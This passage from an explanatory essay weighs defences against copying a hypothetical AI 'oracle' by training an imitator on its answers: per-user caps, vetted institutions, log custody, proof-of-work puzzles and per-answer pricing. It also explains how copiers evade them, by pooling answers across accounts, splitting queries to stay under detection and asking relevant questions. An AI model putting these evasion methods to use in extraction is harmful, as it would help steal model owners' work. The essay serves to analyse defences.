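Requiring every question to be different could make the log more useful to an imitator. In the chess experiments, a network learned far more from varied positions than from positions repeated as often as they are in real games. Varied questions cover a single subject better, but an imitator gets few examples of each subject if the questions are spread across unrelated ones.

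### Users who pool their answers

A cap on each user's queries fails if users can combine their answers, though it seems fairer than a total cap. The accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges each, so the average account would have stayed under a cap of 1,000. In the example of the oracle, 20 customers with 100 answers each could assemble the full ten-year log. The owner therefore has to limit the combined total for everyone who might share answers, but usually cannot tell who they are.

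The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and accounts with high usage for their subscription type. They also recommend that developers, cloud providers and resellers compare records. These checks detect heavy traffic, so they would probably miss 20 customers who each ask ten good questions a year.

The owner could instead admit only a few institutions, after checking the identity of every staff member who will use the oracle. That would keep out most fake accounts and make leaks easier to trace, but it would not stop an insider from copying an institution's archive or a hacker from stealing it. The fewer the institutions, the more of the total log each one is likely to hold. Everyone else would go without the oracle, and the chosen institutions would gain a large advantage over their competitors.

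### Custody of the questions and answers

Training an imitator requires each answer together with its question. To make copying harder, the owner could keep both on its own computers, have customers read the answers under supervision, and delete old questions. But the traffic detectors described earlier compare new questions with past ones, so deleting the records would make copying harder to detect. Supervised reading would also be awkward for a company whose chemists have to make a molecule described in an answer.

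Restricting who can see an oracle's answers no longer works once using an answer makes it public. The patent and label of a marketed drug normally reveal its structure, and other public documents describe the disease it treats and often the protein it acts on. A rival who has never used the oracle can work out roughly what it was asked and add the question and answer to a training set. Mathematicians usually publish their proofs, and competitors can buy a machine and take it apart, but a manufacturing process can stay secret for longer.

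This leak would be slow, because developing a drug takes years and most candidates never reach the market. Perhaps a few dozen of the 2,000 deliverables in the example would become public as drugs within the ten years, though that number is a guess. These would be especially good training examples, because clinical trials would have shown that they work. The owner could prevent the leak only by forbidding customers to sell the drug, which would defeat the purpose of asking for it.

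### A cost for every question

An owner can also make the user's computer do extra work for each question. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that requires the computer to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The puzzle gets harder as the account's questions reveal more about the model.

1. The owner divides the model's training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and has these models vote on every question. If they nearly all agree, the answer reveals little. Disagreement adds more to the account's running total.
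2. The owner compares that total with the total expected from an ordinary customer after the same number of questions. The further the account is above it, the harder the puzzle.
3. The user's computer receives a string of text and has to find an ending for it. A standard function turns the whole string into a sequence of bits, and the first k bits must be zeros. This takes about 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work, while the owner can check the solution with one calculation.

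The defence worked well against attackers who asked irrelevant questions. Using unrelated photographs to copy a handwritten-digit classifier took 74 seconds without the puzzles and almost six hours with them. For an ordinary customer, the time for the same number of queries rose only from 74 to 84 seconds.

The puzzles did little against an attacker with relevant questions. One attack, on the ten-class photographs used in earlier experiments, sent 8,000 queries and also learned from unlabeled photographs. The puzzles increased the attack's query time from 132 to 163 seconds, and the copy was 91.7% accurate, compared with 95.6% for the original. Someone copying a chemistry oracle could also ask relevant questions, since lists of proteins are public.

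The method could penalise honest users, whose questions at the edge of existing knowledge would probably cause the most disagreement among the voting models. Those are the questions for which people need an oracle. The owner would also need dozens of voting models good enough for their disagreement to be informative.

A copier can divide the questions among many accounts so that each account's running total stays low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest pricing each question separately, whichever account it comes from, but left this for future work.

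Charging for each answer is simpler. Zhang and colleagues paid less than two cents per answer for their 10,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini. If an oracle's owner charged $10,000 per answer, a drug company could easily afford an answer that gave it one promising molecule, but a million answers would cost $10 billion. The 2,000 answers in the example would cost only $20 million, which a government or a large AI developer could pay. A high price could therefore prevent copying that needs millions of answers, but probably not copying that needs a few thousand. It would also exclude many university laboratories, including those working on diseases that no company expects to profit from treating.
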